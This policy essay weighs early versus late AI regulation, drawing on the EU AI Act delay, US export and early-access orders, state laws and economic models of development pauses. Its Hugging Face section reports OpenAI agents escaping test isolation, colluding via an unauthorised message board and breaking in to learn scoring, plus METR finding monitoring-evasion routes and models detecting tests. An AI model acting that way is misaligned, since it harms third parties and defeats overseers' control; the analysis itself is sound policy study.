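The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would have delayed the high-risk duties until technical standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Parliament and the member states made those the fixed start dates instead, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The change became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

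The main reason was that the standards were late. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Without one, it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" requires. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Some governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law. The recitals of the European Union's adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give both reasons and add that the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

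The postponement is poor evidence that the EU regulated too early, because none of the reasons for it concerned the harm from systems such as biased hiring software. It does show that a legislature can set duties faster than engineers can turn them into tests. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

The delay will affect some systems for much longer than sixteen months. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring program launched in 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one it may stay exempt until its maker makes such a change. Software makers rarely go years without changing a product, which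 limits the loophole, but the rule also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU's delay only gives it more time without fixing this. Civil rights groups objected to the delay because it would leave people without protection for longer.

The same law also shows Europe acting late. Legislators added a ban on "nudification" systems, which produce fake sexual images of real people, to the original Act after the systems had come into wide use. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators that predictably produce such images because their makers have not installed reasonable safeguards. It took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package.

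### Compliance costs and missing products

The recitals don't quantify the heavier-than-expected burden. The best-known figures are the Commission's forecasts from 2021, when it proposed the Act. It estimated that the provider of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having it checked, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. But the study behind these estimates put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. Large manufacturers usually have one already, while a start-up could spend more on it than its product is worth. The 2026 law partly addresses this by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version.

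Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because the high-risk duties have never applied. Companies have spent money preparing for them, but waiting now looks wiser than having prepared on time for August 2026. If companies expect further delays, fewer of them will be ready in December 2027.

There is little evidence that the AI Act has kept products out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model there because European regulation was unpredictable, but its dispute was about training on Europeans' data, which falls under privacy law. Apple delayed AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Digital Markets Act. In June 2026 a US government order cut off Europeans' access to two of the world's most capable models.

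### The American framework for early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials.

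A clause in the order rules out reading this framework as a mandatory licence. The government gets early access for at most 30 days, but the order does not require officials to reach a decision in that time. Because the tests are classified, the only way for a developer to find out in advance whether its model will qualify is to ask.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

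Anthropic and the US government described the danger differently. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed the technique and found that it exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's letter cited an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak matters more if a hostile intelligence service can use it. But the government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

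The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

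The government relaxed the order on 26 June to let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, the company had promised to work with officials on standards and future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic also added a stricter filter to Fable. Government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

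The order came after the release but before anyone had publicly shown harm. In that way it resembles an interim measure in a competition case, though it took three days instead of months. The Commerce Department saved time partly by acting without review by other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior official told Congress that no such review had taken place and that none was required.

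Outsiders have not seen the evidence needed to judge whether the order was a false positive. Its quick reversal could equally mean that Anthropic fixed a real flaw or that officials had overrated a minor one. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but that testing did not settle the question either.

Nobody seems to have estimated the losses from the nineteen days. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products, so they lost only the difference in quality. Some of the loss was to security, because companies and allied governments had been using the unavailable models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

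### Does this amount to licensing?

On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked it to limit the release. No order compelled OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products. Officials cleared a general release on 8 July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that a programme is not voluntary if companies expect punishment for staying out. He acknowledges that no single step creates a licence but thinks that the steps together do. He does not object to the power itself, and he wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that come with public reasons and a right to go to court. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same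 view of the order in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The best reply is that the government has forced only one company to withdraw its models, under an export law unrelated to the framework, and allowed them back within three weeks. GPT-5.6 may also have been a special case, because the framework did not exist yet. A better test would be a company that refused early access and released its model anyway, but no such case is publicly known.

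If the American framework is a licensing system, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable for companies, such as the published criteria, deadlines and appeals in EU merger control. The framework was reportedly finished in early August, but the administration has not released it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still do not know which models it covers, or whether a developer that joins can share its model with other governments. The delays so far have been short, at twelve and nineteen days, but nothing public would stop the next one from lasting longer, and the FCC held up mobile phones for a decade without planning to.

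The approach also depends on the developer being able to switch the model off. Lawyers at Paul Weiss warn that action after release will not always work, particularly for open-source models, which people can download and keep.

### State laws and federal attempts to override them

Several US states have written their own advance rules. The best known is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

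SB 53 lets developers release models without permission, which makes it less burdensome than a prior-approval rule. It also gives the state information it could use to write stricter rules later. Its computing threshold may become outdated quickly, however, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The law requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027.

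The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. A proposed ban on state AI rules failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 his administration sent Congress recommendations for a single national approach. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) places the June order in this series. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the effect depends on judges and Congress. Meanwhile, a developer planning for the next five years has to guess which rules will survive, as internet providers did during the dispute over net neutrality.

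### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

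The incident offers a small test of action after the fact, because the harm was real, the responsible company was known and several parties responded:

| Response | Date in 2026 | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| METR publishes its investigation | August | About one month |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | About one month |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models after a different containment failure | 20 September to 1 October | About two months |
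| METR reports gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | 22 October | About three months |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | About four months |

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and made substantial changes. METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes a three-week test in which two researchers found several ways an agent could avoid the company's monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. By October it was monitoring all such runs for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that frontier training no longer has live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

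These corrections came faster than any that competition authorities achieved in the telecoms and technology cases, but OpenAI chose them and could reverse them. METR has no legal power to demand access, so its findings also depended on the company's cooperation. The September failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, shows that the first changes were incomplete.

Legal duties seem to have played a small part. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most of its definition depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody would probably count only if a model had deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In Europe, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, after the break-in. LawAI, a legal research institute,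 has since responded to a series of containment failures by calling for mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate, because it considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient.

California's lawsuit is the first major attempt to hold OpenAI legally responsible. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. California sued four months after the incident, which is quick compared with the 21 months between Netscape's complaint and the main case against Microsoft, but any remedy is still a long way off.

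## Where AI meets these conditions and where it does not

Governments want AI oversight to keep markets competitive and to prevent dangerous uses and failures, such as help with biological weapons or a system that escapes its developer's control. The telecoms and competition cases apply directly to the first aim, because the laws, the kinds of harm and many of the companies are the same, but they apply to the second only by analogy. Easterbrook thought that markets would often correct a regulator's mistake in tolerating harmful conduct, because the profits of a company that overcharges attract competitors, but no similar process limits the damage once somebody has used a model to make a weapon.

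The aims can also conflict. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download makes the market more competitive but can never recall the model.

| Condition from the earlier cases | Competition in AI | Dangerous uses and failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay costs more when** | | |
| lock-in comes before the authority acts | Not yet for chatbots | Possible, if thousands of products rely on one flawed model |
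| outsiders need the company's cooperation | Yes, for assistants that need WhatsApp or a phone | Yes, for outside testers |
| nobody can undo the harm | Partly, once a buyer has absorbed a rival's staff | Yes, for downloadable models |
| evidence disappears | Yes, after companies combine | Partly, as models learn to recognise tests |
| the authority cannot impose a remedy | Less so in the EU, which has interim measures | Often, because most safety commitments are voluntary |
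| **Early rules cost more when** | | |
| approval has no deadline | Rarely relevant | A risk in the unpublished American framework |
| they set terms for things not yet built | Yes, for data centres and new models | Rarely relevant |
| they describe one technology | Yes | Yes, especially thresholds for training computation |
| they have no review date | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

### Have AI markets locked in?

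In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that competition authorities are trying to correct a failure nobody has observed. His main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft committed about $13 billion from 2019, and OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. Critics feared that Microsoft would keep the leading model to itself, but that exclusivity ended in January 2025, and OpenAI then signed cloud deals with CoreWeave and Google. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75 per cent of the American chatbot market, against 9.4 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot and almost 6 per cent for Google's Gemini.

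Barnett's best point is that blocking the partnership in 2019 might have kept OpenAI out and left the market to Google. Training a leading model costs so much, with such a high risk of failure, that ordinary venture investors might not have paid for it. His earlier paper, *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, similarly found that capable entrants could generally get the money, chips and computing they needed.

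However, British and American regulators were already examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board the following July, and the partnership's exclusivity ended six months after that. Official scrutiny may therefore have produced some of the openness that Barnett cites as a reason for less scrutiny. ChatGPT's market share shows that a new company can beat the established platforms, but its lead may not last. Netscape had about 80 per cent of browser use before Microsoft started giving away a browser with Windows.

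The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, makes a related argument on its blog, Truth on the Market. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* describes a market in which OpenAI leads among consumers, Anthropic seems to have an edge with businesses, and Google and Microsoft have distribution but are not assured of winning. It warns that stopping the big platforms from investing in AI start-ups could protect today's leaders from their strongest challengers.

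Compass Lexecon gives a better argument for acting early than most supporters of early action do, although it advises authorities to study first. A market *tips* when customers converge on one supplier, which can be efficient or unavoidable. But a market could also tip towards a company because the company tied its AI to a product people already had, and its dominance could then spread to neighbouring markets. Authorities would find this extremely difficult to correct afterwards.

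But Compass Lexecon finds that only the hardware is concentrated so far, and doubts that chatbots lock people in as operating systems did. It also expects the most likely remedy, making products work together, to remain feasible after a market has tipped. But that remedy can still come too late, as it probably did in the Microsoft server case.

### Opening an old platform and opening a new investment

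The dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp meets the conditions under which delay is harmful better than the OpenAI partnership does. Rival assistants need Meta's cooperation to reach WhatsApp's users, and Meta has its own assistant to protect. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened an existing investigation on 25 November and imposed interim measures in December, before Meta's new terms were due to take full effect on 15 January 2026. The European Commission took until June, and MLex's *Italy, Brazil’s speedy WhatsApp interventions highlight limits of EU rules* reports that the Commission's top enforcer thinks EU law restricts how quickly it can act.

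*Why the EU's Push to Open WhatsApp to Third-Party AI Assistants Threatens* (2026), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, replies that AI developers can reach customers through their own apps, office software and other platforms. Truth on the Market's *Act First, Learn Later* objects to the timing of interventions. Within about a week in June 2026, authorities in several countries intervened in AI products, mostly before any final decision had established harm, and the article says such measures "front-load the costs of being wrong".

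That is true, but waiting for a final decision shifts the early harm to the excluded rivals. Courts can limit the damage from a hasty order. The same article reports that a court in São Paulo suspended the daily fine Brazil's competition authority had imposed on Meta. The AdSense decision against Google stood for five years before a court annulled it. An early order that a judge can suspend within weeks may therefore do less lasting harm than a slow final decision that turns out to be wrong.

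Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) goes much further. It draws on the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to propose that AI companies offer computing power, models and distribution to everyone on fair terms, before anyone shows harm. Authorities would deal with particular abuses afterwards. Brookings, a Washington think tank, discloses that Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors, though the proposal would constrain all three.

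The evidence on network sharing supports only part of this plan. Opening WhatsApp resembles sharing old copper wires, because Meta built the service years ago. Opening data centres is more like sharing fibre, because much of what companies would have to share is new or unbuilt (Compass Lexecon puts expected worldwide AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion). As with fibre, a duty to share could discourage companies from building, an effect Brookings does not discuss.

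### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between acting early and late on dangerous uses and failures of AI as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. According to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk by the time the evidence was strong.

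AI poses Collingridge's dilemma with much less time to act. In June 2025 a report for California's governor stated that AI models still could not carry out programming projects lasting several days. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer half an hour. By December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The EU's Digital Markets Act took more than three years to go from proposal to binding duties, so a law based on what AI can do now may be out of date by the time it applies.

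The earlier worked example of option value assumed that a rule would work as well next year as today. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) explains why it may not. Closing a border can stop a disease before it spreads, when officials know little about it, but is much less useful once the disease is everywhere and they know a lot. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken even as the evidence of harm improves. The analogy fits a model that people are copying, or a flaw in a model that many other products rely on, but it fits less well when a model is on the developer's own computers.

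A developer can withdraw such a hosted model quickly, as happened when an American government order took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos away from every customer. Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's terms, *k*, the cost of reversal, is low for a hosted model and practically infinite for published weights. It could therefore make sense to review a hosted model after release but check an equally risky downloadable one beforehand. However, the low *k* applies only to the model itself, since switching it off does not erase instructions it has already given to somebody planning an attack.

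Waiting may also produce less evidence than governments expect. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Scams, privacy violations and fake sexual images are easy to see and have identifiable victims, so authorities can write rules based on what has happened to them. Waiting for similar evidence of harm from AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control over AI could mean waiting for a disaster.

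### What California learned from tobacco, oil and the internet

California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. The report argues that evidence should include forecasts, simulations and experience with other industries, as well as harm that has already occurred. It examines three industries in detail.

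The internet is their example of lock-in. Its designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count connected machines, got out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them in a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its weaknesses were hard to remove.

The tobacco and oil cases are about who holds the information. Researchers had good evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still paid for statements stressing uncertainty to the public, and supported organisations that called for more studies. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The first federal warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, was a single line. Exxon's scientists later forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company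 publicly called such forecasts speculative.

These cases are the best support for the claim that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation. AI developers also know more about their models than anyone else, although Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies. People can ask for evidence in good faith, especially about a danger that has not yet appeared. One useful test of a company's good faith is whether it supports the disclosure and outside testing that would produce the evidence it wants.

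The three cases give less support to imposing restrictions before there is evidence. Governments had strong evidence about tobacco and failed to act on it, which is a different problem from acting under uncertainty. All three industries also caused harm, so the comparison leaves out false alarms and cases such as voice mail, where caution kept a useful product from buyers. Bommasani and colleagues add successes such as seat belts and building codes, but no early rule that proved to be a mistake.

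Their estimate of the cost of poor internet security is also unreliable. They put it at "millions of dollars annually" for the United States and then cite losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure shows how much money stricter early rules would have saved, or how those rules would have affected the openness that Brookings credits for the internet's growth.

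### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Economists have used two models to look for a policy between banning a technology and waiting for harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. People learn about the danger by using the technology more widely and by letting time pass. Wider use is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting postpones the benefits.

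In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. At scale ℓ, society gets a payoff *v* that rises with ℓ if the technology is good and falls if it is bad. The company gets *g*(*v*), where *g* is a convex function, meaning that the company cares more about the gains and less about the losses than society does. The regulator first works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information:

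maximise E[*v*(ℓ₁) + β*v*(ℓ₂) + β²*v*(ℓ₃) + …], with ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ ≤ ℓ₃ ≤ …

Here β is below 1, so later periods count for less. The solution becomes the cap for each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company can go slower without penalty but may never exceed the cap.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose expanding the technology is worth 1 to society if it is safe and −2 if it is dangerous. The company receives the full gain but bears only half of the loss. Society gains on average if the chance of danger is below one in three, but the company wants to expand if the chance is below one in two. A regulator that puts the chance at 0.3 allows the expansion. If the company privately knows the chance is 0.6, it holds back, which is also better for society. If it knows the chance is 0.4, it expands and society loses on average, but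 the regulator would also have chosen to expand based on its own estimate of 0.3.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap guarantees the regulator a result at least as good as it could have achieved by running the technology itself. No other policy offers a better guarantee across all the ways the company might learn, or all the preferences of this kind that it might have. If the number of possible scales is finite, the cap is also the only policy with an equally good guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

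The result depends on three assumptions:

- Nobody can reduce the scale of the technology once it has grown.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company is more eager to take risks than society is.

The first assumption fits AI models with published weights better than hosted ones. The third fails when a company holds back something useful to protect its other products, as AT&T did with its answering machine. A cap cannot make such a company go faster. The regulator must also be able to measure and enforce the cap, and the theoretical model leaves out foreign rivals that ignore it. The cap guarantees a minimum result but may not produce the best average one.

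The model does not imply that AI needs a tight cap today. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm by June 2026 and people had learned a lot from them. That is a reasonable reading, but a good outcome does not prove that the risk was small beforehand, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

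### When a later pause is better

Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model treats waiting as a way to discover whether a technology is dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that the danger is real and asks how to use extra time to reduce it. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research. Its hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe in a given month, is:

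(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 halves the hazard. During a pause, the second danger disappears but the first remains. If the laboratory afterwards resumes the path it was on, each month of a short pause reduces the total hazard by:

*mA* − *w*

A month's pause reduces total hazard by *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard incurred during a month's pause. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At the start, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the transition is left to make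 safer.

So an early pause is usually better. Gan then derives the condition for a later pause of the same length to be better. The extra protection it gives after the later date must exceed the protection lost between the two dates plus any extra danger during the pause itself. Two things could make that happen. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and lessons learned on weak models may lose their value as models change. The scenario, with a 12-month pause, shows how much each matters:

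| Safety research productivity at the end | Knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in catastrophe risk if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

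Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes occur together, and then it adds only about 3 points. A regulator that also caps the monthly hazard has less choice about when to pause, because a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap. In the last row's scenario, no 12-month pause keeps the hazard below a cap of about 0.05 a month. With a cap of 0.15, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, because earlier research would lose too much of its value and later research would begin after the breach.

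The reductions are large because Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. A lower figure would shrink the benefit but leave the best starting dates unchanged. Those dates depend more on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys, that officials can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends when the 18-month journey does.

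Not knowing how productive safety research is also limits what a government can promise. In the scenario, the final model's hazard without any safety knowledge is 57 times the cap of 0.05. Even if all computing power went into safety research, closing that gap would take 17.2 months. The government allows 30 months in total, so if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. Under Gan's assumptions, a government would therefore gain a lot from measuring how quickly safety research reduces hazard before it promises a cap or a deadline.

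### Middle courses

Governments can also act early without banning products or fixing prices, and the least expensive way is to require disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers publish information about their safety practices and testing, that the law protect employees who report problems, and that somebody collect reports of harm after release. These duties produce evidence whether or not the feared danger is real.

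New Zealand's experience suggests that disclosure has to cover the fact in dispute. In that case, it was the cost of serving Telecom's unprofitable households. For AI, it may be the results of failed safety tests. The tobacco case shows that outsiders also need to be able to check what a company reports.

Disclosure could also help with competition. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and senior staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, and licensed its technology, for an estimated total of more than $1 billion. Barnett accepts that such deals deserve attention, but he objects to the US Justice Department's proposal that Google notify it of every AI investment. Notification would add some cost and delay to small deals, but it would let authorities review deals they might otherwise miss. Many of the suspicious drug acquisitions fell just below the reporting threshold.

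Testing before release resembles prior approval, so it needs a deadline, as EU merger review has. For a hosted model, a government could let the release go ahead if officials miss the deadline, because it can still order a withdrawal. The same default would be much riskier for published weights. Since models can detect tests and may behave differently during them, a short test may find a danger but can't establish that there is none.

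Rules triggered by measured ability are meant to delay the burden until there is evidence to justify it. Some companies already work this way. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without waiting for anyone to be harmed, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. But the company ran the tests and chose the threshold itself, and Bengio and colleagues note that most such arrangements are still voluntary. A law could set the threshold and require outsiders to do the testing.

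A model's ability is harder to measure than the computation used to train it, but training computation is becoming a worse substitute for ability. Developers now improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold. Kolt and colleagues point out that the EU can change its list of high-risk AI systems, but it is unclear what evidence would lead it to do so. The EU's three-criteria test for telecoms is clearer, because it sets out when regulators should remove a duty as well as when they should impose one.

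An expiry date guards against rules that last for decades, like the forty-year restrictions on AT&T. In the first worked example, a needless rule cancelled the whole advantage of acting early in under seven months, so the five-year reviews of European telecoms law are probably too slow for AI. But if rules expire often, companies may postpone compliance in the hope that a rule will lapse, much as American telephone companies made new investment conditional on the end of network sharing. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the duty to test and report permanent while letting the thresholds expire each year unless the regulator renews them. Companies would know what kind of work to prepare for, and an outdated threshold would not stay in force just because nobody had repealed it.
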